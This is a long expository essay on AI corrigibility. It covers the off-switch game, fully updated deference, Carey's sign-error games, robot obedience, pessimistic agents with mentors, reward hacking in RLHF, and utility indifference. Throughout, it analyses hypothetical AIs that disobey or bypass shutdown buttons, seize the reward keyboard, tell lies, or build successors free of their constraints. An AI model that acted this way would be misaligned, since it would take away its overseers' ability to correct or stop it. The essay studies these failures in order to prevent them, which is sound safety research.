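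The designers want an AI that treats an attempted shutdown as evidence that its own reasoning will reach the wrong conclusion, even after it has taken that evidence into account. Nobody knows how to specify this, since an agent that updates on the evidence will normally trust the result. Arbital suggests a possible starting point in "Death in Damascus", a puzzle in decision theory in which a near-perfect predictor tells an agent that it will die in whichever of two cities it chooses. The agent in this puzzle at least has to reason about the fact that its own choice will be wrong.

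### What the two sides dispute

Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and co-wrote the off-switch paper, answered Yudkowsky in an exchange published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). To illustrate the problem, the post describes an AI that is sure people want the universe tiled with paperclips in their favorite color but doesn't know the color. When its makers try to shut it down, it asks them for the color, then kills them and makes red paperclips.

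Russell objected that this AI is completely certain of something completely false, which could only happen if its designers had given every objective other than colored paperclips a probability of zero. With a broader prior, the AI would keep proposing cautious actions, asking permission and watching what people do. It could also propose staying on to observe, and by the off-switch theorem, it has a reason to do so unless it already knows what the human will decide. Russell asked what the problem would be if the observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

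Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the cost of looking, which can happen well before it is certain. The table above supports him, since at σ = 0.25 the robot is still uncertain, yet a cost of 0.001 is enough to stop it from asking. Russell's claim is exactly true only if the human's answers are free and reliable.

A more direct reply supposes that the true function is one of the three. In that case, an AI that expects to score 90 if it stays on and 60 if people take over is judging both outcomes by people's own standard. If its estimates are right, people would be making a mistake by shutting it down. If they are wrong, the AI has overrated its own ability to learn or underrated people's, and better-calibrated beliefs would fix that. On this view, fully updated deference combines two other problems, a prior that may exclude the truth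 and commercial pressure to build systems that act effectively even at the expense of accurate beliefs.

The reply is correct about the example, but it implies that the AI isn't corrigible, since the AI accepts correction only when its beliefs favor doing so. Greater intelligence won't necessarily remove the errors in those beliefs. The prior and the model of human behavior determine what the AI counts as a mistake about values, so a more capable AI may just reach the wrong answer sooner.

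Russell also argues that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI learned a function 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable utility, probably far more than they could get on their own. But he defines the 0.1% by this result, so he doesn't say how accurate the learned function must be to achieve it. Yudkowsky, who like Russell offers no measurement, thinks every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on an average so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

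Russell and Yudkowsky both think that an AI with a fixed and known objective won't want people to switch it off. Yudkowsky also grants that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that the right rule would produce an AI that people could safely leave in charge. According to Astral Codex Ten, they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's works if it can.

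The disagreement is about whether an AI's uncertainty about reward spares designers from having to get value learning right. Many researchers want corrigibility as a safeguard because they expect the prior to be wrong or the available data to fit several incompatible sets of values. Uncertainty can't provide that safeguard once the AI has finished learning. It may still be useful for a long time before then, especially if designers can keep improving the prior as AI systems become more capable. That is a reasonable hope for a transitional period, but it depends on progress in value learning, the problem that corrigibility was supposed to let designers postpone.

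The blog also reported MIRI's doubt that anyone knows how to build such an agent. Russell replied that this holds only for AIs based on deep learning. He said future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, as some game-playing programs already do by pairing neural networks with conventional search. The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in 2025 has that design, and it infers its partner's goal. But every goal it considered was an arrangement of blocks that its program could represent exactly, and Yudkowsky had already granted that researchers can train systems to pursue crisp goals in environments the programmers fully understand. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still treats making an AI optimize a human's utility function as a difficult open problem, while the off-switch game assumes that the AI already does this.

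### An agent with a sign error

Carey built a set of small games to show what happens when the model is wrong. In each game, a human recommends an action at every step and the AI decides whether to follow it. The AI tries to maximize her reward but doesn't know one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It learns about θ from her recommendations, assuming that she recommends the best action except for random slips in fewer than 1% of cases.

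The AI first chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The risky action is therefore slightly better if θ is 0, and a disaster worth −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the AI calculates 2 + 52θ instead. Such an AI values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. If her orders are as good as they can be, the true rewards are:

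| | Correct formula (90%) | Sign error (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 |

The bottom right case has a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) and contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. The other three contribute 1.45 in total, so the human's expected reward from the game is −1.05, and no strategy of hers can make it positive.

Carey then adds a shutdown button, which the human can use after the AI has started the risky course of action. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty AI calculates that continuing is worth at least 2, so it ignores the shutdown order, and the loss is the same as before.

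The AI is uncertain about its objective, as the off-switch argument recommends, and it has the right prior over θ, but it has no doubt about its formula, which is wrong. No value of θ would make stopping the right order by that formula, so the AI can only treat the order as a slip. A slip is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the order gives it no evidence about θ, and repeating the order wouldn't help. A worst-case rule applied to θ wouldn't help either, because continuing scores higher than stopping under the faulty formula in both cases. Gleave gives a more everyday example in a comment on his post with Freedman. An AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream won't believe you when you ask for chocolate, since it may decide that you are too embarrassed to admit to such a plain taste.

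If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the human can get a positive expected reward by ordering the safe action first, then ordering a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. A working AI follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty one disobeys it but then has to shut down, earning 0. The expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

This works only while the AI can't bypass the button. In the next game, it can reach the risky outcome without passing through the state where the button works. The faulty AI does so because it expects the human to sometimes order a shutdown by mistake, and bypassing the button is its only way to avoid those mistakes. The −50 outcome again occurs in 5% of cases, which makes the game a losing one.

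Carey tried two changes to the AI's reward to prevent this. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the faulty AI stop, but it makes the working AI stop too, so the game is worth 0. The second was a simple form of utility indifference, in which shutting down gives the AI the same reward it would have expected from continuing. Small incentives then determine what it does. If avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward, it allows the human to shut it down. If avoiding the button slightly increases its reward, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware, it avoids the button and the disaster follows. Small incentives would also determine whether an AI removes its own ability to shut down, or builds a successor that lacks it.

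One could tune the reward so that the AI is exactly indifferent, but then its preferences don't determine what it does. Telling it to obey the human whenever it is indifferent doesn't help either. It would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, so it would obey her on everything there, and giving it autonomy would have little point.

These games prove that the failure is possible, not that it is common. Carey chose the 10% and the 50, and with the same rewards the first game would break even at an error rate of about 6%. Gleave points out that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, and that as far as he knows the inventors of CIRL never claimed it would be corrigible under Carey's assumptions. That is a fair defense of the theorem, which requires the AI to have a correct posterior. But Carey's point is that reward uncertainty keeps an AI correctable only if the programmers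 get the prior, reward formula, list of actions and method of approximation right, whereas a separate shutdown mechanism might depend on one small piece of code that they could verify. His routing game shows that this code would also have to leave the AI with no reason to avoid it.

The sign error is the simplest case, but Carey notes that a mistaken prior causes the same problem, and that a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much the AI values later rewards, causes related ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's result as a limit on the off-switch argument.

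### When a robot does better by disobeying

Obedience has its own downside when people make mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured it in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), using a model where a human repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. It can then obey or do what it thinks she would prefer.

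Suppose a human gives the best order four times out of five, and each wrong order, if followed, lowers her reward by 5. If the robot always obeys, she loses 1 per round on average. A robot that has learned the weights in her reward function can avoid this loss by overruling her wrong orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot is never worse on average than an obedient one, and that blind obedience is best only if the human is perfectly rational. The more error-prone she is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence of what she wants. In their simulations, with ten actions and ten features, obedience fell over time until the robot followed only the orders that were best.

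"Should Robots be Obedient?" shows that a robot's deference fades as it learns. Three of the paper's four authors also co-wrote the off-switch paper, so they are describing their own approach. The fading is harmless and even desirable if the robot's model is correct. The paper also tests what happens when the model is wrong.

Leaving out features that matter to the human made the robot less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes worse for her than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient robot. With too few features, there may be no weights that explain an order. Suppose the robot's only options have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), where (0, 0) is doing nothing. Under any weights, at least one of the other two options is as good as doing nothing or better, so the robot has no reason to obey an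 order to do nothing. Now add a third feature, which is 1 for both of those options and 0 for doing nothing. A large negative weight on this feature would mean that the human dislikes any intervention, so the robot can infer from her order that she prefers it to do nothing.

A robot can also be wrong about how often the human makes mistakes, and the effect depends on how the robot learns. One method, maximum likelihood, ignores the prior and picks the weights that make her orders most probable. If the robot misjudges her error rate, all the estimated weights change by the same factor, so its ranking of actions and its behavior stay the same. The theoretically best robot combines her orders with a prior, and relies more on the orders the more reliable it thinks she is. If it overestimates her error rate, it relies too much on the prior and can disregard orders that it should follow. The maximum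 likelihood robot is also the most likely to obey her first order. Milli and colleagues suggest that designers may want to give up some theoretical performance for a method that is less sensitive to such errors.

A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post similarly argues that human irrationality need not do much harm if the robot knows exactly how the person errs. The danger comes when the robot has the wrong model of those errors or considers the wrong range of possible values.

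Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can use to detect that its features are inadequate. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and checks whether a maximum-likelihood robot that saw only that order would have followed it. With the right features, the maximum-likelihood robot should almost always follow the order. If it fails to do so too often, the robot being tested concludes that its model can't explain the human and continues to obey her indefinitely. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimates. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the performance of a robot that was missing features and did not hurt one with the right features in the long run.

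Carey gives a case in which such a test finds nothing wrong. A human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but a programming error makes the robot record both as the same action. It predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test, and begins to act for itself, always performing the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every later order to shut down while its records show complete agreement with her. The test compares the human's behavior with the robot's description of it, so it can't find an error that doesn't show up in that description. In the discussion below the post on fragility, one of Freedman and Gleave doubts that anyone can reduce such errors to zero without simulating human minds, and prefers systems that keep several models of the human or don't depend on one.

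## The case for a pessimistic agent

An agent that averages its models of what people want acts as if it had no doubts, as the hedge robot did with its 5.4. A pessimistic agent acts on the least favorable model it still finds plausible. The hope is that this will make it careful even in situations its designers never thought of.

### An unfamiliar tile

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) tested an early version of this idea in a small simulated world called Lavaland. A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those and checks it on a map without lava. The robot then operates on maps where 5% of the squares are lava. If it takes her reward function literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

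The paper proposes that the robot treat the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. The robot assumes that she probably chose a function that leads to good behavior, by her own standards, on the map she had in mind. On a map without lava, functions that punish lava, ignore it or reward it all produce the same behavior. The robot can therefore learn a good deal about the value of grass from her choice but nothing about the value of lava, which remains highly uncertain in its posterior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this inference relies on Alice having roughly solved the design problem for the training map.

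Uncertainty about whether lava is harmful won't by itself keep a robot out of it. Suppose crossing a lava square scores 3 more than taking a detour, before counting the lava itself, and the robot considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava's mean value is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected value crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot draw a sample of reward functions from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. Crossing now scores 3 − 10 = −7 and the detour scores 0, so the robot goes around.

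The experiment had four versions, and the measure in each was the number of runs in which the robot touched lava. In two versions the robot had sensors that identified the terrain, though in one of these, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In the two harder versions the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, and Alice had forgotten that lava might exist. The cautious robot did substantially better than the literal one overall. It did worst when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because a mislabeled lava square could look exactly like the goal.

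The experiment used a toy problem. The team did not test a robot that inferred a posterior and then averaged over it, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from caution. The argument for caution rests on the algebra of averaging, which is sound.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change what the robot does. In the hedge example, leaving the hedge alone was worth 0 under every hypothesis. But adding the same amount to the value of every option under a hypothesis leaves the preferences unchanged, so the designer could instead set cutting to 0 under each one. Leaving the hedge alone is then worth −10 if the owner is tidy-minded, −2 if she hardly cares and +20 if she is thinking of the birds. Its worst case of −10 is lower than the 0 for cutting, so the robot that plans for the worst case cuts the hedge. The change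 doesn't affect the robot that maximizes expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. Setting the value of the robot's starting position to zero makes it stay put when it is very unsure. Setting the average value of its training experience to zero worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the remedy to be using the posterior to ask the designer further questions, though their own robot did not do this.

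### Cohen and Hutter's agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized pessimistic agent that has unlimited computing power and can ask for help. Its hypotheses are world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward based on everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. This puts all the hypotheses on a common scale and avoids the trouble with reference points, but the agent's doubts about what people want then take the form of doubts about what produces the reward.

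At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over the world-models.
2. It ranks them from most to least probable and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β, the pessimism level.
3. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under every model in this set, counting later rewards for less, and keeps the lowest figure.
4. It picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest.

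Suppose four models have posterior probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%. With β at 0.8 the set contains the top two, and with β at 0.95 it contains the top three. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under the top three models, while a modest plan is worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. At the lower β, the bold plan has the better worst case, 0.8 against 0.6, so the agent chooses it. At the higher β, the bold plan's worst case falls to 0.1 and the modest plan's to 0.5, so the agent chooses the modest plan. The agent is cautious only about which model is right, because it still averages over chance events within each model.

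Such an agent would explore very little by itself, since some plausible model usually predicts that a new action will go badly. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent also has a posterior over mentor-models, which are guesses about how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks if

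sampled mentor value > worst-case value of its own best plan + Z

where Z is a fresh random number above zero, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. If the agent's best worst-case value is 0.6 and the sampled mentor value is 0.8, it asks whenever Z is below 0.2, which happens 10% of the time. If the sampled mentor value is 0.5, it does not ask. It always asks if every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

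The mentor then chooses the action. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, the agent proposes nothing, and the mentor acts only when the agent asks.

### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, all of which assume that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models and that the mentor's true policy is one of its mentor-models. They consider the first assumption mild because the set of world-models can be enormous. They also assume that the rewards people actually give never fall below some fixed positive amount, so that the agent runs out of acceptable plans only finitely many times. They do not assume that situations repeat or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

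The first result is that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. The comparison always starts from the agent's current position, so if the agent has lost something it can't get back, the mentor it is compared with has suffered the same loss.

The second is that the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to 0, so the mentor's influence has to come mainly from early precedents rather than continued supervision.

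The third result is the main argument for the agent's safety. It applies to any event E that has never happened, such as a robot cutting down a hedge. If β is high enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will never in its whole lifetime take the action that first makes E happen, though the mentor might.

The proof compares the true model of the world with a twin that is identical until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever after. Until E happens, both models predict the same observations and rewards, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities. If the twin's posterior probability is above 1 − β, it must be in the agent's set, because the models left out have a combined probability of less than 1 − β. Any plan that starts by causing E then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent picks a different plan or, if every plan scores 0, asks the mentor.

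Bad luck can still lower the posterior of the true world, and that of its twin along with it. But the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and the same holds for any other fraction. This gives the bound

δ ≤ (1 − β) / w<sub>E</sub>

where w<sub>E</sub> is the prior probability of the twin. If w<sub>E</sub> is one in a million and the designers want δ to be at most 1%, they need a β of 0.99999999. The twin of a world as complicated as ours could easily start with a much lower probability than that. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long period first, which would raise the probability of the true world and its twin together.

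The event E must also be simple enough for a program to check at every step whether it has just happened, within the time and memory limits that define the agent's set of models. Otherwise the twin won't be among the agent's hypotheses. The designers need to know roughly how hard this check is, but they don't need to be able to write it. In a plainer account with the same title on the AI Alignment Forum, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" (michaelcohen, 2020). The theorem may cover this event even though nobody can define it formally.

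This is impressive because any list of forbidden outcomes will leave something out. But the theorem covers only actions that cause the event immediately. Cohen's post points out that "taking an action that will probably lead to E later" is also an event, and may be too complex for the same set of models to detect.

A pessimistic agent can be mostly responsible for an unprecedented event without taking the final step that causes it, as an example in the paper shows. The mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½, so the agent learns to favor heads. Let E be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the choices are biased. Cohen and Hutter show that E is certain to happen under the agent's policy, however high β is. If E is also simple enough for the theorem to apply, a very pessimistic agent will probably not be the one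 to cause it. Both statements can be true only if the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, after the agent has built up nearly all of the bias.

### Satisfied operators and pressed keys

Cohen and Hutter also have an informal argument that may matter more in practice. Suppose an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent could explain its past rewards by how satisfied the operator is or by which keys somebody presses. Both explanations fit all the data so far, because the operator types higher rewards when more satisfied.

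The two explanations imply different rewards if the agent seizes the keyboard. Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to the explanation that reward depends on which keys are pressed, and 10% to the explanation that it depends on the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first explanation and 0 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.8 under both.

| Agent | Seize the keyboard | Honest work | Choice |
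|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.9 | 0.8 | Seize |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.85 | 1 | 0.8 | Seize |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.95 | 0 | 0.8 | Work |

At 0.85, the set contains only the model in which the keys count, so pessimism changes nothing. At 0.95, the set contains both models, and the agent works honestly because honest work is acceptable under both. An expected-value agent could even have reason to tamper as an experiment to find out which model is right.

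More experience of honest work won't resolve this doubt, since the two explanations predict the same rewards for it. This makes pessimism attractive for value learning, where the data may always fit several incompatible goals. Cohen's post suggests that β could be much lower here than the theorem requires for preventing catastrophes. But the agent must include the benign explanation among its hypotheses and give it enough weight. Cohen and Hutter call their reassurance informal and say they have not settled the matter.

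### Whether such an agent would be useful

Nobody can run this agent except with a very simple set of models, because otherwise it would have to maintain exact probabilities over a vast collection of possible worlds and evaluate every plan in each plausible one. In a post, Cohen calls it "definitely not tractable" and accepts that practical approximations might lose the safety guarantee. The strongest approximations would probably replace the exact calculations with ordinary machine learning, and the theorem does not cover such systems.

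The more basic worry is that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe would accomplish little. The agent needs more observations before it acts as β rises, and Cohen concedes that with β at a safe level, it might never become much better than a person. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme worst-case learning did more harm than good.

They argue that people very often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real. An agent with β at 0.99 could use those patterns to outperform its mentor. This is plausible, but 0.99 is far from the 0.99999999 in the example above. The argument for usefulness and the guarantee of safety may therefore apply to very different agents, and no experiment shows whether some β makes an agent both useful enough and safe enough.

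Rohin Shah summarized the paper for the Alignment Newsletter in a comment on Cohen's post and compared pessimism to impact measures, which penalize an agent to stop it from changing the world much, whatever its goal. Both try to prevent catastrophe without knowing what people value, so both have to treat large good changes and large bad ones alike. Shah doubted that any such method could be both strict enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He still thought it an underrated point that avoiding existential risk might only require AI systems not to do drastic things in new situations, and that risk aversion is one way to achieve this.

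Shah added that with a high enough β the agent may end up always handing the decision to its mentor. Strictly, the second theorem rules this out, because the probability of asking goes to 0 for any β below 1. But the theorem sets no limit on how long that takes. An agent could ask at nearly every step for a century without contradicting it, so Shah's objection still holds for anyone deciding whether to build the agent.

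### Training against an adversary

Cohen's post ended with an idea for approximating the agent, in which an adversary looks at the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. Cohen's later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, turns this into a training method. The agent acts in the real world and collects data. The adversary tries to learn a world-model that gives the agent low rewards, but the model must predict this data nearly as well as the best available one. The agent then trains inside the adversary's model, which Cohen calls Adversaryland.

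The adversary's leeway takes the place of β. If the best model has a prediction error of 1.00 and the leeway is 5%, the adversary may use any model with an error of up to 1.05. More leeway lets it choose models that predict worse outcomes, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

Cohen uses lying to show how a developer might argue that the agent is safe. The developers supply data in which every lie received the lowest possible reward. The most likely model of this data may well be that people punish the lies they detect. But the data also fits a model in which every lie receives the lowest reward, detected or not, and the adversary can choose that model. The same argument applies to tampering with feedback. The agent can even try subtle lies that no human has ever faced, and the adversary's model will assign those the lowest reward too. Training therefore covers actions that the agent would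 otherwise first encounter in deployment.

The argument is appealing, but it depends on the adversary finding the right model. To punish a subtle lie, the adversary needs something close to the concept of lying, rather than the concept of a detected lie. A weak adversary may settle on a cruder model that lowers rewards elsewhere, and the agent will then look safe in training for the wrong reason. The post reports no experiments.

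Cohen applies the same reasoning to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the standard example, a system guards a diamond, and a second program must report whether the diamond is still there. Training on human judgments may produce a program that reports the truth, or one that predicts what a person watching a video of the diamond would believe. A thief could fool that person. Cohen proposes training many such programs and raising the alarm if any of them reports a theft. This works as long as at least one of them reports the truth, though false alarms are a drawback.

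Cohen suggests selective pessimism. An agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie but treat other questions in the ordinary way, such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would remove much of the paralysis, but it would also lose part of the 2020 theorem's appeal, because the designers would have to decide which dangers the agent should be pessimistic about and supply examples of them. Alternatively, the designers could try to make the absurd models more complex, so that a less pessimistic adversary couldn't use them.

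Cohen says that if pessimism does make an agent useless, it will at least have failed gracefully. That is true of an agent that declines to start a risky project, but less so of one that stops acting halfway across an intersection, where doing nothing is also dangerous.

### Pessimism in language models

Developers already use simple forms of pessimism in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may find answers that score highly but that people would dislike, which researchers call reward hacking.

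One remedy is to lower the score of any answer that the reward model is unsure about. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this to a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Before choosing, the system subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score. With a multiplier of 1, an answer that scores 8 with an uncertainty of 3 drops to 5, and one that scores 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5 drops to 6.5, so the system returns the second.

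This penalty can be the same thing as planning for the worst case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, with a whole region of plausible weights. The lowest reward that any weights in the region give to an answer turns out to be

estimated reward − √B × u

where B sets the size of the region and u is larger for answers in directions that the earlier training data barely covered. The system can therefore calculate the worst case over infinitely many reward functions almost as cheaply as a single score.

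Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that includes averaging and worst-case planning as its two extremes:

effective reward = −k log E[e<sup>−r/k</sup>]

Here r is the uncertain reward and k is the strength of the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. For the hedge robot's three hypotheses, the formula gives about 5.0 when k is 100, −1.5 when k is 10 and −17.7 when k is 1. The result approaches the mean of 5.4 as k grows and the worst case of −20 as k shrinks. So, at least in this setting, an expected-value agent and a pessimistic one differ only in degree.

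In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) present the method closest to Cohen's adversary. They alternate between training the language model to score well on the current reward model and making the reward model more pessimistic. They argue that a language model can then be trained on the resulting reward without the usual limits on how far it may drift.

These methods make part of Cohen and Hutter's proposal practical, because they let developers compute a pessimistic score with a reasonable amount of computation. But a penalized score only leads the system to choose a different answer, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand the decision to somebody else. The theorem about precedent also doesn't carry over, because it requires a set of world-models that is sure to include the truth, and the uncertainty in these scores comes from a network's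 learned features instead. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last difficulty with agents meant to cope when the truth lies outside their set of models.

### The golden handcuffs

Cohen's most recent agent still has a mentor but no longer uses an explicit worst case. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose.

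This agent maximizes plain expected value. It is cautious because, for every simple event that has never happened, its prior includes worlds in which that event leads to −L forever after. Past experience cannot rule out these worlds, so the expected value already accounts for the possible catastrophe.

The agent hands control to a mentor if the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a 1 in 500 chance that all future rewards will be −999 is enough to trigger this, because even if the rewards are otherwise a perfect 1, the average is 0.998 − 1.998 = −1. The agent also hands over control at random times so that it can learn from its mentors. The probability of this is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and 1 in 100 at step 1,000,000, and the mentor keeps control for a while each time.

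The new agent is simpler than its predecessor and has stronger theorems. The 2020 paper proved only that the agent would eventually catch up with its mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors and prove that the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short of the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T<sup>2/3</sup>, where T is the total number of steps. The safety result no longer has a δ. If L is at least 2<sup>K+C</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects an event and C is a constant, the agent never causes that event before a mentor does. With a still larger L, the agent waits until the mentors have caused the event many times.

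Safety still conflicts with usefulness, and the new theorems can be used to estimate how much. For an event with K + C of only 20 bits, L must be about a million. The bound on the agent's shortfall contains a term of 6(L + 1)<sup>2</sup>T<sup>2/3</sup>. Since the shortfall can't exceed 1 per step, the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken more than 10<sup>38</sup> steps. The agent might do far better than the bound, but no experiment has tested this. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether designers can find an acceptable balance.

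They acknowledge other limits too. No computer can run the agent exactly, though they think existing machine-learning techniques might approximate it. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it will not achieve anything that requires a simple kind of event its mentors can't bring about. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

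## The case for building corrigibility in separately

A pessimistic agent and the robot in the off-switch game both consult their own hypotheses before letting anyone stop them. Researchers who want corrigibility as a separate property argue that an agent's willingness to stop shouldn't depend on its beliefs about value, because people most need to stop it when those beliefs are wrong.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a robot's beliefs about what people want are badly wrong, and a 5% chance that a separate shutdown mechanism fails. If the two failures are independent, there is only a 0.5% chance of both. If the robot instead accepts shutdown only when its beliefs about what people want support doing so, the mistake that makes shutdown necessary can also make the robot refuse it, so the chance of a robot that is badly wrong and refuses shutdown could be as high as 10%. Even an imperfect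 mechanism therefore helps, as long as it fails for different reasons than the robot's beliefs do, which is easier to arrange if the mechanism rests on fewer assumptions.

The agent's uncertainty may not cover the actual mistake, as with Carey's sign error. In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell a system to maximize people's internal satisfaction, and expect that they can tell it if they are dissatisfied. The system is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people by turning it off.

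It is hard to make a safeguard independent of the agent's goal, because an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to defeat it. In Carey's games, hard-coded obedience to a shutdown button worked only until the agent could bypass the button. Soares and colleagues expect the same problem with penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button, because the agent would search for ways to influence the programmers that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They consider it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the programmers expect the search to fail. They compare it to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A separate safeguard therefore has to remove the agent's incentive to resist, which is much harder than adding a shutdown button.

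### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky's most ambitious version of this goal is an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that would believe, as they do, that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that it should ask before doing anything drastic or strange. If it calculated that some action had an enormous expected utility, it would suspect an error and check with the programmers. Even if it had also calculated what they would say, it would allow for a mistake in that calculation and let them review the action anyway.

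Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this behavior, because of the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can about its programmers, perhaps by disassembling them, its own formula gives it no further reason to defer to them. In Arbital's proposal, the agent would accept that the formula itself may be wrong in a way that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

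An extra hypothesis doesn't help. Suppose the hedge robot assigns a 10% probability to its whole method of working out the owner's wishes being mistaken. To average over this possibility, it needs a figure for what cutting would be worth if the method were mistaken. If the figure is −20, cutting is worth 0.9 × 5.4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.86 overall, and the robot cuts. If the figure is −100, cutting is worth −5.14, and the robot leaves the hedge alone. Either way, it acts on a figure that came from the method in doubt. If it can ask the owner, the new hypothesis may give it a reason to, but only if its model of her implies that her answer would reveal the mistake.

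The Arbital entry describes the problem as interesting because it may have a simple solution. Human values are complicated, but the core of corrigibility might be the same for aliens building an AI, or for an AI building another AI. Paul Christiano has argued that training which rewards deference could make corrigibility a stable attractor, so that a roughly corrigible system would tend to correct its remaining errors. According to *The Veto Variable*, no result yet settles whether he is right. The Arbital entry warns that nobody could test such a system thoroughly, since it might seem corrigible while less capable than people and then reinterpret the core principle once it became more intelligent. It therefore recommends also using specific measures, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, and keeping the core principle as a second line of defense.

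Nobody has formalized the hard problem of corrigibility. Researchers working on specific designs have pursued the smaller aim of removing the agent's reason to interfere with a shutdown button or an update.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An intelligent AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong looked for a utility function that would make the AI indifferent to what the detonator does, so that it would have no reason to do this.

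The difficulty is setting the payoff for shutdown. Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 10 units from its work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and puts the chance of a press at 20%. Completely blocking the button or alarming the programmers would each reduce that payoff by one unit, but alarming them would also raise the chance of a press to 90%.

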